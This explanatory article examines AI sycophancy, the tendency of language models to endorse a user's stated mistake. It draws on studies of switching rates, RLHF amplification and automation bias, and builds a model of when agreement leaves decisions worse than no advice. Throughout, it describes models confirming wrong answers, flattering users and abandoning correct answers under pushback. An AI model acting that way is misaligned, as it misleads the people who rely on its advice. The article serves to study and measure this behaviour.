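# AI advice that agrees with a user's mistake: effects on the quality of decisions

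## What happens when someone with a wrong first answer asks an AI for advice?

People often ask an AI assistant for a second opinion after they have done a sum, settled on a diagnosis or decided who was at fault in a quarrel. If their first answer is wrong, a second opinion helps only if it differs. But language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, tend to agree with what the user has just told them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. For several years researchers have measured how often it occurs, and more recently they have begun to measure how it affects users' decisions.

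Suppose a freelance designer has a taxable profit of 60,000 and has to decide how much to pay the tax office. The rate is 10% on the first 20,000, 20% on the next 30,000 and 30% on anything above 50,000. She sees that her profit reaches the top band, applies 30% to all of it and gets 18,000. The right total is 2,000 + 6,000 + 3,000 = 11,000.

The figure of 18,000 is her initial judgment, meaning the answer, estimate, diagnosis or leaning a person holds before seeing the AI's advice. She then writes to the assistant. She could give only the profit and the schedule and ask for the total, in which case the assistant would have no view of hers to agree with. Or she could say that she got 18,000 because she is in the 30% band, and ask whether that looks right. The model would then compose its reply from text that includes her answer and her reason for it. The assistant might advise her that the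 total is 11,000 and explain the bands, or it might confirm that 18,000 is correct. She then makes her decision, which need not follow the advice. If she overpays by 7,000, the assistant may have endorsed her mistake, or it may have corrected her and she ignored it. An experiment has to record every step to distinguish these cases.

### Four combinations, one chance to correct

If a question has one right answer, the person's first answer and the AI's advice can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations.

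| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | True confirmation: both have 11,000 | False conflict: she has 11,000, the AI gives 18,000 |
| Person wrong | True conflict: she has 18,000, the AI gives 11,000 | False confirmation: both have 18,000 |

Advice can correct an error only in a true conflict, where the user is wrong and the advice is right. In a true confirmation there is no error to correct, and in a false conflict the advice can only mislead. In a false confirmation, the advice gives the user no sign of the mistake. The bottom right cell also includes a less common case, where the user and the assistant are both wrong but give different answers, as when she has 18,000 and the assistant gives 15,000. If she followed the advice, her total would be closer but still wrong, though the disagreement might prompt her to check the schedule again. Also recording whether the final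 answer is right turns the four cases into eight.

The corrective value of advice is how often it turns a wrong initial judgment into a right final one, minus how often it does the reverse. The gains come from true conflicts, where correct advice contradicts a wrong judgment, and the losses come from false conflicts, where wrong advice contradicts a right one. An assistant that always agreed with its user would eliminate both. It would confirm the mistakes of people who started out wrong (false confirmation), but it would also protect people who started out right from bad advice (true confirmation). How much sycophancy harms decisions therefore depends on how often people start out wrong, how good the assistant's independent answer would have been, and how readily people follow it.

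### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated view rather than to the evidence. A false confirmation does not prove sycophancy, because the assistant may have misread the tax schedule in the same way as the designer and would then have answered 18,000 whatever she wrote. Asking the same question twice, once with her figure in the message and once without, distinguishes the two causes. If the assistant answers 11,000 without her figure and 18,000 with it, the error is a sycophantic confirmation.

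*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the researchers swap the order of the options, which removes lucky guesses. The sycophancy rate is the share of those questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's answer. Requiring only one change raises the rate, since a model tested with several wrong opinions has several chances to fail.

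An assistant can also agree with a user in several ways, which affect the decision differently. It can endorse the answer by telling the designer that 18,000 is correct. It can select supporting arguments, for example by pointing out that 30% is the rate for profits above 50,000 and that underpayment carries penalties, but leaving out the lower bands. Everything it said would be true, but she would still overpay. Or it can flatter her by praising her careful bookkeeping before giving the right total of 11,000. This may affect how she feels about the assistant, but she still learns the correct amount.

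Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score these failures under separate rules in *FIGS*, a test of assistants in long conversations. On average across eight models, assistants gave up a supported position under pressure in 33% of conversations, weighed evidence unfairly in 18%, and gave praise or blame out of proportion to the facts in 16%. An assistant can break several rules in one conversation. Older tests often did not clearly distinguish sympathy from sycophancy. *FIGS* scores sympathy on a separate scale, so an assistant that acknowledges a user's frustration while holding to the facts does not count as sycophantic.

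### Why training on preferences can produce it

Part of the cause is how developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers then tune the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. If the raters favour agreement, this training rewards the assistant for agreeing.

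There is good evidence that people prefer AI replies that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed preference data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In both, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones and trusted the sycophantic model more.

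Even a slight preference among raters for agreeing replies can make a model agree much more often, because tuning amplifies it. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons between otherwise equally good replies. A standard reward model turns this into a reward advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In the usual form of RLHF, a parameter β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, and optimal tuning multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, so a model that agreed in 20% of such cases before tuning would agree in about 65% afterwards. These numbers are illustrative, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops a formal account of the same amplification. It also proposes a remedy that prevents agreement from rising during this stage of training and otherwise keeps the assistant as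 close as possible to the one ordinary tuning would have produced.

Preference ratings are only part of the cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, shifted towards an answer that someone in the prompt claimed was right, and they shifted further for a professor than for a stranger with a record of mistakes. Later stages added a tendency to drop an answer when the user objected. In the Tülu-3 models this tendency peaked after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo-2 models it grew at every stage. So a developer who removed all bias from the preference ratings would probably still have a somewhat sycophantic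 assistant.

### How often models endorse a wrong answer

How often a model switches to the user's wrong answer depends heavily on when the user states it. Yao and colleagues drew 20 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and kept those that a model answered correctly on its own. They then put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before each question, naming a wrong option. Models that had been through post-training (the training stages after text prediction) switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of these questions, depending on the model. When the user instead said the same sentence after the model had answered correctly, the models switched on 61% to 100%. The designer who states her total at the outset is closer to the lower range. The higher range would apply if she asked for the total, received 11,000 and then told the assistant that she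 thought it was 18,000.

A low switching rate is weaker reassurance than it looks, because it can result from a model's confidence in its own answer rather than from giving the user's claim less weight. In the same experiment, Yao and colleagues measured a model's lead, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one, and the push, the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, if a model gives the right option a probability of 0.90 and the suggested wrong one 0.02, its lead is ln 45, or about 3.8. A push of 2 leaves the answer unchanged, while a push of 4 is large enough to overturn it. Post-training made the leads roughly two to twenty times larger but did not make the models give the user's claim less weight. The larger leads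 are why the post-trained models switched less often than their base versions in the single-message test. A large lead makes a model just as hard to move when its own answer is wrong and the user is right.

Some of the push toward a user's wrong answer comes from the answer being mentioned, not from deference to the user. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had between a third and three quarters of the effect of a user insisting on B. The main tests also used small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning beforehand. The tests are therefore better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it occurs in the assistants most people use.

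The most current figures come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested eight assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another language model played the user, following a plan to steer the conversation towards a favoured conclusion and adapting to the assistant's replies. A separate model graded the transcripts. Across 390 scenarios, the share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About two thirds of the failures were mild, meaning that the assistant could have removed them by fixing one clause.

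These rates don't measure how often the assistants fail on ordinary questions. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models tested, had failed. The failures include undue praise and slanted drafts as well as endorsements of a wrong claim. Of the failures the grader cited, 94% came after the assistant's first reply, so someone who asks only once would probably see far fewer.

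*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao on questions derived from online searches, which are closer to everyday use. Each question was asked with and without a user's incorrect belief. With reasoning mode off, DeepSeek had the highest rate of switching from a correct answer to the user's incorrect one, at 12.1%. Rates were much higher on questions where a model had first expressed uncertainty. With reasoning on, Qwen switched to the user's wrong answer on 56.1% of these questions and Doubao on 39.8%. In one sense the user lost less in these cases, because an uncertain reply would not have given them the right answer, but they did lose a warning that the question was open.

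Users also tend to give reasons, as the designer did when she mentioned her tax band. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) imitates this by adding a wrong answer and a justification to each problem. In one version the justification contains deliberate fallacies, and in another it is a real mistake that a model had made on the same exercise. Asking the model to reason step by step gave no clear protection.

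Developers also publish measurements of sycophancy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines it as "Unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", which covers both tone and substance. An investigator model probes the assistant in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a judge model scores each one on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models. The company describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but readers can't work out from this how often the designer would hear that 18,000 is correct.

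In the 2023 and 2024 studies that Yao and colleagues review, chat models dropped a correct answer on 10% to 80% of questions when the user pushed back. The ranges in newer studies are about as wide. The rate depends so much on the wording of the message, the model's certainty and the user's persistence that a single figure for "how sycophantic AI is" would mean little.

### Compared with what?

These rates describe what assistants do. To find out whether the designer ends up with a better or worse decision than they would have made otherwise, researchers use two comparisons. One is a no-AI control, a group that decides without AI advice. The other is a candid assistant, which is set up to judge the user's view on its merits and disagree when warranted.

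One assistant can correct more wrong answers than another and also mislead more people who were right. Suppose 100 people do the same sum and 40 get it wrong. A candid assistant gives the right total to 30 of the 40, and 20 of them accept it. It also gives a wrong total to 6 of the 60 who were right, and 2 of them accept it. A sycophantic assistant gives the right total to only 15 of the 40, and 10 of them accept it, but it never contradicts anyone who was right.

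| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Sycophantic assistant | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Candid assistant | 20 | 2 | 78 |

The sycophantic assistant has a corrective value of 10 per 100 decisions, compared with 18 for the candid one. Eight fewer people reached the right answer with the sycophantic assistant than with the candid one, but the group still did better with it than with no assistant. An article could truthfully call the sycophantic assistant harmful or helpful, depending on which one of these comparisons it reported.

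The zeros in the top row are a doubtful assumption, because people left alone sometimes reread the schedule. If 15 of the 40 would have caught their own mistake that way, the group without AI would finish at 75, and the sycophantic assistant would have left people worse off than having no AI. An experiment therefore needs a control group without AI, because comparing people's answers before and after the advice cannot show what they would have found by themselves.

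Researchers usually make an assistant candid by instructing it to be, and the wording of the instruction matters too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy under repeated pressure was 81.9% when it was told to be objective, 59.6% with no such instruction, and 8.7% when it was told to be strongly sycophantic. An experiment that compares the objective version with the strongly sycophantic one therefore measures a much wider gap than a user would see by switching from an ordinary assistant to a candid one.

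A person deciding whether to consult an AI assistant at all needs a comparison with people who don't use one, while a developer deciding how the assistant should behave needs a comparison with a candid assistant. Cheng and colleagues assigned participants to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, which addresses the developer's question. Only a group without AI can show whether those participants would have judged better without opening a chat.

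## How does this differ from trusting a machine too much?

Researchers were studying people who rely on faulty machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in cockpits and hospitals. They call the failure automation bias: a person accepts a machine's output, or its silence, in place of their own checking. The phrase comes from a study of pilots in a simulated flight, according to Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*

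In *Automation*, a late-1990s report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

Skitka had 80 students fly a simple simulated aircraft. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though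 they had been told that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 against 84 for the others.

"Trusting a machine too much" only roughly describes the problem. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and found that it worsened the decisions of some readers who said they distrusted it. A reader may spend so long dismissing false marks that she searches the rest of the image less carefully. She may also start to require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient whose image the software left unmarked.

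### What wrong machine advice does to doctors

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They did the first reading without AI. In the other three, a supposed AI program labelled each image normal or abnormal. One of the researchers had chosen the labels and made 12 of them wrong.

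Four of the wrong labels marked a cancer as normal. On these images, the radiologists failed to request a scan in 2.7% of readings without AI and in 20.7% to 33.0% with it, depending on how they received the result. With AI, the rate was lowest when the program also drew a box around the suspicious area on images it labelled abnormal, perhaps because this left the radiologists more attention for the other images. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so each percentage is based on about 20 readings, and the 95% confidence interval around the 2.7% runs from 0.4% to 16.0%. The increase is large enough to be convincing, but its size is very uncertain.

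Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, asked 50 general practitioners to judge ten skin lesions, first alone and then with the output of a fictitious AI. On the two lesions where the AI was wrong, correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22% and correct management plans from 54% to 25%. On the other eight, where the AI was right, correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% for five everyday lesions and from 37.5% to 54% for three harder ones. Across all 500 diagnoses, the doctors gained about 58 correct ones and lost 24, a net gain of about 7 per 100. That figure depends on the researchers' choice to make the AI right on eight lesions out of ten.

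*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found an even wider gap. It collected 2,760 mammogram scores from 92 radiologists. The scores were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. This gap is harder to interpret, though, because the breasts with wrong suggestions may have been harder to score anyway, and no group scored them without AI.

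A doctor and a machine can also make the same mistake separately. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, on cases chosen for their difficulty. An assistant running on GPT-4o listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but a random draw decided whether the doctor could see them.

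When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where the doctor could see it, and in 19 of 47 where the doctor could not. The difference was not statistically significant, with an adjusted odds ratio of 2.08 (95% interval 0.89 to 5.19). At the rate in the hidden group, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened even if the doctors had not seen the suggestion, so counting all 29 as doctors following the machine would overstate its influence.

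One possible reason for so many shared mistakes is that the assistant's only information came from the conversation, in which the doctor chose the questions. A doctor who suspected the wrong disease early would ask about its symptoms, so the assistant would receive information mostly about those. Overall, the visible suggestions helped. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations with them, compared with 62.3% without them. One of the author affiliations listed in the paper is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

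### Where the error starts

In the X-ray, skin and mammogram studies, the researchers fixed the machine's output in advance, so it could influence the doctors but they could not influence it. Sycophantic confirmation starts with the person's error. The designer gives the assistant her figure of 18,000, and the assistant returns it as its own answer. If the assistant would have endorsed 15,000 just as readily, its agreement gives her no information about her tax, even though it looks to her like a second opinion.

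The two failures can also harm different people. Someone who never lets a machine overrule her own judgment is safe from false conflicts, because she will not give up a right answer when an AI contradicts it. Her refusal to defer does not protect her from sycophantic confirmation, because she only has to keep the wrong answer she already had.

### Would the advice have changed?

A researcher can test for sycophancy by checking whether the advice changes when the designer states a different view and the facts stay the same. The researcher asks the same question with her figure of 18,000, without it, and with some other figure, which shows whether the assistant follows whatever view she states. If it answers 18,000 every time, the false confirmation is coincidental rather than sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) argue in *SWAY* that the usual definition of sycophancy already implies such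 a test, because saying that a model shifted towards the user's view implies that it would otherwise have answered differently.

A changed answer is sycophantic only if the facts have stayed the same, because new facts can justify a change. If the designer adds that 5,000 of her profit is exempt from tax, a good assistant gives her a lower total. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) therefore counts a shift towards the user's view as sycophantic only if it comes at the expense of independent judgment, which excludes genuine agreement.

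Models can also give different answers to the same message, so the result is often a matter of degree. Suppose the assistant answers 18,000 in 10% of runs when the designer gives no figure, and in 40% when she says she got 18,000. Then at least three quarters of the endorsements of her figure, (40 − 10)/40, would not have occurred without her statement. Nobody can tell whether any particular endorsement is one of these.

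The test works even where nobody knows the right answer. Bhalla and Gligorić took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and added a sentence leaning for or against one verdict. They divided how often a model gave that verdict when the sentence favoured it by how often it did so when the sentence opposed it, and used the base-10 logarithm of this ratio as the score. Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which corresponds to giving the verdict about 3.3 times as often when the sentence favoured it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as often. The score does not show which of the two replies differs from what the model would have said unprompted, so finding that out also requires a version with no stated view.

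In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers wrote up each dispute from both parties' points of view, swapping which party was "me" and which was "them". A model that favours the same party both times is agreeing with a position, while one that sides with "me" both times is agreeing with the user.

### Three hard cases

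An image classifier may call a cancer normal just after a clinician has done the same. If the classifier receives only the image, the clinician's opinion cannot affect its output, so the false confirmation is coincidental. Bernstein and colleagues' study probably contains many such cases. For the eight healthy patients whose X-rays the program labelled abnormal, the radiologists had already requested an unnecessary scan in 51.4% of readings without AI. The clinician may feel as reassured as the designer does, but hiding the clinician's opinion from the classifier would change nothing. A classifier that makes different mistakes from the clinician would help.

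A chatbot may repeat a figure merely because it appears in the conversation. Suppose the designer pastes in a forum thread that mentions 18,000, says she doubts it, and still gets 18,000 as the answer. The chatbot is wrong, but it has not adopted her view. Now suppose the figure appears only because she wrote that she got 18,000, and the chatbot would have repeated 15,000 if she had written that instead. This is sycophantic confirmation, even if the chatbot would have followed a stranger's figure just as readily.

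In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a wrong answer was right, and varied who had supposedly made it. The four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, adopted the wrong answer somewhat more often when it came from a user than from a neutral third party, and far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that models agree merely to please the reader.

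Models do seem to defer somewhat more to the user than to other people. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports significantly more agreement with wrong opinions that begin "I believe" than with those that begin "They believe". The mechanism hardly matters for the designer's decision, because the model repeats her mistake either way. It matters to a developer, who could remove all special deference to users and still have a model that repeats their mistakes.

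The hardest case to classify is when a user adopts the AI's error and then asks the AI to confirm it. Suppose the designer gives no figure, the assistant wrongly answers 18,000, and she shows automation bias by accepting this without checking. She then writes, "So I owe 18,000, right?" and the assistant says yes. The test applies to this second reply on its own. If the assistant would have held to 18,000 even if she had said 11,000, it is repeating its own mistake. If it would have switched to 11,000, its confirmation depended on what she said. Either way, she has no second source, because the figure came from the assistant. An experiment therefore has to record her initial judgment before any advice. If it recorded her view only before the second message, it would wrongly treat the error as hers.

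### Different remedies

One common safeguard against automation bias is to have people decide before they see the machine's output. This does not always work, since the general practitioners decided first and the wrong output still halved their accuracy. With a chatbot, deciding first can also backfire, because people may mention their answer in the message and a sycophantic model may adopt it.

Warning people about machine errors also helps with only some of them. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that explaining errors of omission and commission reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Adding a second crew member or the word "Verify" to each instruction reduced neither error. The training helped when the machine gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. When an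 assistant sycophantically confirms a user's mistake, it gives no new instruction to be suspicious of.

Remedies for sycophancy can leave automation bias untouched or make it worse. Keeping the user's view out of the message doesn't prevent an error the model would have made anyway. Making the model harder to sway can also make it ignore good information. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%, and the suggestion was correct for half of the questions. A model that disregards a correct laboratory report will give more wrong advice, and a doctor prone to automation bias will follow it.

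### An experiment that separates them

To separate an AI's agreement with a user's mistake from the user's excessive trust in the AI, an experiment has to randomise what the AI is told about the user's view. Every participant first writes down a judgment. One random draw determines whether the assistant receives that judgment with the question. Another determines whether the participant sees the reply, as in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation.

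| | Participant does not see the reply | Participant sees the reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant not told the view** | How often both make the same mistake by coincidence | How often an independent AI error changes a right answer |
| **Assistant told the view** | How often the assistant adopts the person's mistake | How the adopted mistake affects the final decision |

The participants who see no reply also serve as the no-AI control. To measure automation bias, we look at people who started out right and whose assistant did not know their view. The bias appears as extra wrong final answers among those who saw a mistaken reply, compared with those whose assistant made such a mistake but who did not see it. The effect of sycophancy on decisions appears among people who started out wrong and saw a reply, because more of them will still be wrong at the end if the assistant knew their view than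 if it did not. The same comparison among people who started out right shows how many of them sycophancy protected from bad advice.

The draw must change only what the assistant knows about the user's view, which is difficult. An assistant that knows the designer's figure may open with "You're right that it's 18,000", which could persuade her more than the total alone. Asking for replies that don't refer to the user removes that difference but makes the chat less like a real one. Users also mix opinions with facts. If a patient writes "I think it's just a migraine, I've had them for years", deleting the whole sentence would hide the medical history along with the guess, and the assistant might do worse without that history.

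## When can agreement leave a decision worse than no advice at all?

If the assistant confirms the designer's figure of 18,000, she overpays by 7,000. She would probably have overpaid without the assistant too, because she had settled on the figure before asking. The confirmation makes her decision worse only if she would otherwise have found the mistake, perhaps by rereading the schedule or calling an accountant.

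A small model shows how often an assistant would have to agree before its users did worse than people with no AI. The author made the model as an illustration, using plausible guesses for its values rather than estimates from a study.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a user starts right | 0.60 |
| q | Chance that the AI is right when it answers independently | 0.85 |
| f | Chance that a user who is wrong accepts right advice | 0.55 |
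| g | Chance that a user who is right accepts wrong advice | 0.44 |
| s | Share of cases in which the AI echoes the user's answer | varies |
| r0 | Chance that a user who is wrong finds the mistake without AI | 0.10 |
| r1 | The same chance after the AI has agreed | 0.02 |

Without AI, the share of people who end up right is

p + (1 − p)r0

With AI, it is

(1 − s)[p(1 − (1 − q)g) + (1 − p)qf] + s[p + (1 − p)r1]

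The first square bracket covers independent replies. The second covers echoes, after which everyone who started right stays right.

Suppose 100 people do the designer's sum, and 60 start right and 40 start wrong. Without AI, 4 of the 40 find their mistake, so 64 finish right. An assistant that never echoes gives 34 of the 40 the right total, and about 19 of them accept it. It also gives 9 of the 60 who started right a wrong total, and about 4 accept it, so about 75 people finish right. If the assistant echoes half the time, about 68 finish right, and if it always echoes, about 61 do. People do equally well with and without AI when the assistant echoes in about 77% of cases.

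Some of these values are close to measured ones. In two of the tasks in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people's first answers were right 59% and 71% of the time. The general practitioners in Micocci and colleagues' study corrected about half of their wrong diagnoses of everyday skin lesions after correct advice, and abandoned about half of their correct ones after wrong advice. The break-even point depends heavily on r0 and r1, but good measurements of these are much harder to find.

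The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Each question has one right answer, and a wrong answer gets no credit for being close. (With numerical estimates, people often average their own figure with the advice, so advice that moves partway toward their figure can still help.) People who start with the right answer never abandon it on their own. The AI repeats right and wrong answers equally often, and its own answer is as likely to be right for people who start wrong as for people who start right.

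In practice, the AI may be more likely to make mistakes on sums that users also get wrong. Suppose its own answer were right 65% of the time for people who started wrong and 98% for the others, still about 85% overall. The break-even point would barely move, because the AI would correct fewer people but also mislead fewer. The model also ignores people who reject right advice and then find the mistake themselves. If they found it as often as people without AI do, the break-even point would rise to about 0.79.

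### Echoing alone only removes the benefit

With these values, an independent reply raises the chance of a right final answer by 10.7 percentage points on average, compared with no AI. An echo lowers it by (1 − p)(r0 − r1), or 3.2 points, so it takes more than three echoes to cancel out one independent reply. Agreement can leave users less accurate than people without AI only if it changes what they do next. If it had no effect on checking, r1 would equal r0, and users of an assistant that always echoed would be exactly as accurate as people without AI.

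Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They imagine a user who correctly applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but doesn't know that the chatbot picks its evidence to fit the user's stated view.

Suppose everyone in a group gives one of two explanations a 60% chance and the other 40%. Each person names one to the chatbot, with 60% naming the first and 40% the second, and receives a piece of evidence that has an 80% chance of favouring the one they named. The 56% who receive evidence for the first explanation become 86% sure of it, while the other 44% become only 27% sure of it. The group's average confidence in the first explanation is still 60%. If the first explanation were true and the evidence had an 80% chance of favouring the true explanation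 instead, the average would have risen to 74%.

On average, the group learns nothing from the chatbot and isn't misled by it either. But over repeated exchanges, individual members grow more certain of whatever answer they first gave. This added certainty leads to worse decisions only if it affects how they act, for example by stopping them from looking further.

A study by Naveed and Fain gives some idea of how close real assistants come to the break-even point. On contested opinions, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a version told to be objective and 89.5% for a strongly sycophantic version. These rates don't measure s directly, because the assistant would sometimes have held the same view anyway. If we assume that the objective version never echoed users, the ordinary version echoed them in about 37% of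 cases and the sycophantic version in about 77%. The comparison with the break-even point is rough, since these questions have no agreed right answer.

The questions in Yao and colleagues' tests did have right answers. When a wrong answer was stated at the outset, models adopted it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer by themselves. Batista and Griffiths cite another study in which models agreed with wrong beliefs more often, at an average rate of 63.7% across seven model families and a maximum of 95.1%. Most of these figures are below 77%, so in the worked example an ordinary assistant would usually leave people better off than no AI.

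That conclusion depends on users rarely finding their own mistakes. If 30% of people who start wrong caught their mistakes without AI, 72 of the 100 would finish right without it, and the break-even point would fall to 0.20. Even if people who reject correct advice then caught their mistakes at the same rate, the break-even point would be only about 0.40.

The break-even point is also lower for users who seldom accept advice, because they gain little from the independent replies. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants had to decide under time pressure whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. When they chose wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched to the right answer in 15 of 66 cases. When the recommendation was wrong, they gave up a right answer in only 2 of 31 cases. Putting these rates into the model (f = 0.23, g = 0.06) gives a break-even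 point of about 0.50.

### Do people stop checking when the AI agrees?

In the model, all the net harm from echoing comes from people who check less after the AI agrees than they would have alone. There is good reason to expect people to check less, because an echoed mistake doesn't seem wrong to the person who made it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of chatbot users, one participant verified answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me", and 11% of participants said they did not verify content at all.

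*EUCA* (2021) reports that people were less interested in the explanation for an AI prediction, such as a house price or diabetes risk, when the prediction matched their expectations. Some didn't want an explanation at all. A few still wanted one, including a person who wanted reasons to give anyone who thought the house price too high.

Agreement probably makes people check less by making them more confident. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor’s perceived level of trustworthiness*, people's confidence averaged 70 when their decision matched the advice and 55.6 when it did not, whether or not the adviser seemed trustworthy. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, people who were more confident in a visual judgment less often chose to see the evidence again, even after accounting for their accuracy.

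A little information can also make people less likely to look for more. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people who were taught a little asked for further information about 15 percentage points less often than people taught nothing, and about 22 points less often than people taught a lot. An assistant that confirms 18,000 and adds a line about the 30% band may likewise make the designer less likely to look further.

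Evidence that people check less after agreement than after disagreement does not settle whether agreement is worse than no advice, though, because contradiction may prompt checking that would not have happened without AI. Several participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* said that a recommendation that conflicted with their own decision prompted them to reflect. If contradiction explains the whole difference, people who hear that they are right check as much as they would alone. They miss a useful prompt, but r1 equals r0 and they are no worse off than without AI.

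*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues. People who answered medical questions with an AI available checked facts less, and were less accurate, than people who had no AI. But the experiment compared having an AI with not having one, so it doesn't show that agreement caused these differences.

Yazan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right on half of them. A browser extension recorded which other pages they visited. Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on their own characteristics, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did. If those habits hold when a chatbot agrees with the user, its agreement doesn't change how much either group checks.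 However, the chatbot's answer was on the page by default, so the experiment can't show what people do when a chatbot confirms an answer they have already chosen.

Skipping a check makes a decision worse only to the extent that the check would have improved it. In the same experiment, people who consulted another AI were more accurate, but people who used web search were not. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which searching online raised the probability of believing false or misleading news articles by 18% to 22%. So r0 may be quite low even for people who check diligently.

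People may also keep searching, but mainly for information that supports their choice. Schulz-Hardt, Frey and colleagues found that the more members of a group had chosen the same option before a discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting it. Greater confidence and commitment explained part of the effect. Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased information search in homogeneous groups*, found that moderately confident groups could still search in a balanced way, depending on the task they expected, while highly confident groups favoured supporting information whatever the task. If an assistant's agreement has the same effect as a colleague's, the designer might reread the schedule and notice only the line that mentions 30%.

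### The second opinion that nobody asks for

Without AI, the designer might have asked an accountant. r0 should include the chance that the accountant would have corrected her, which could be far higher than her chance of finding the mistake on her own. An assistant that agrees with her may do the most harm by making it seem unnecessary to ask the accountant.

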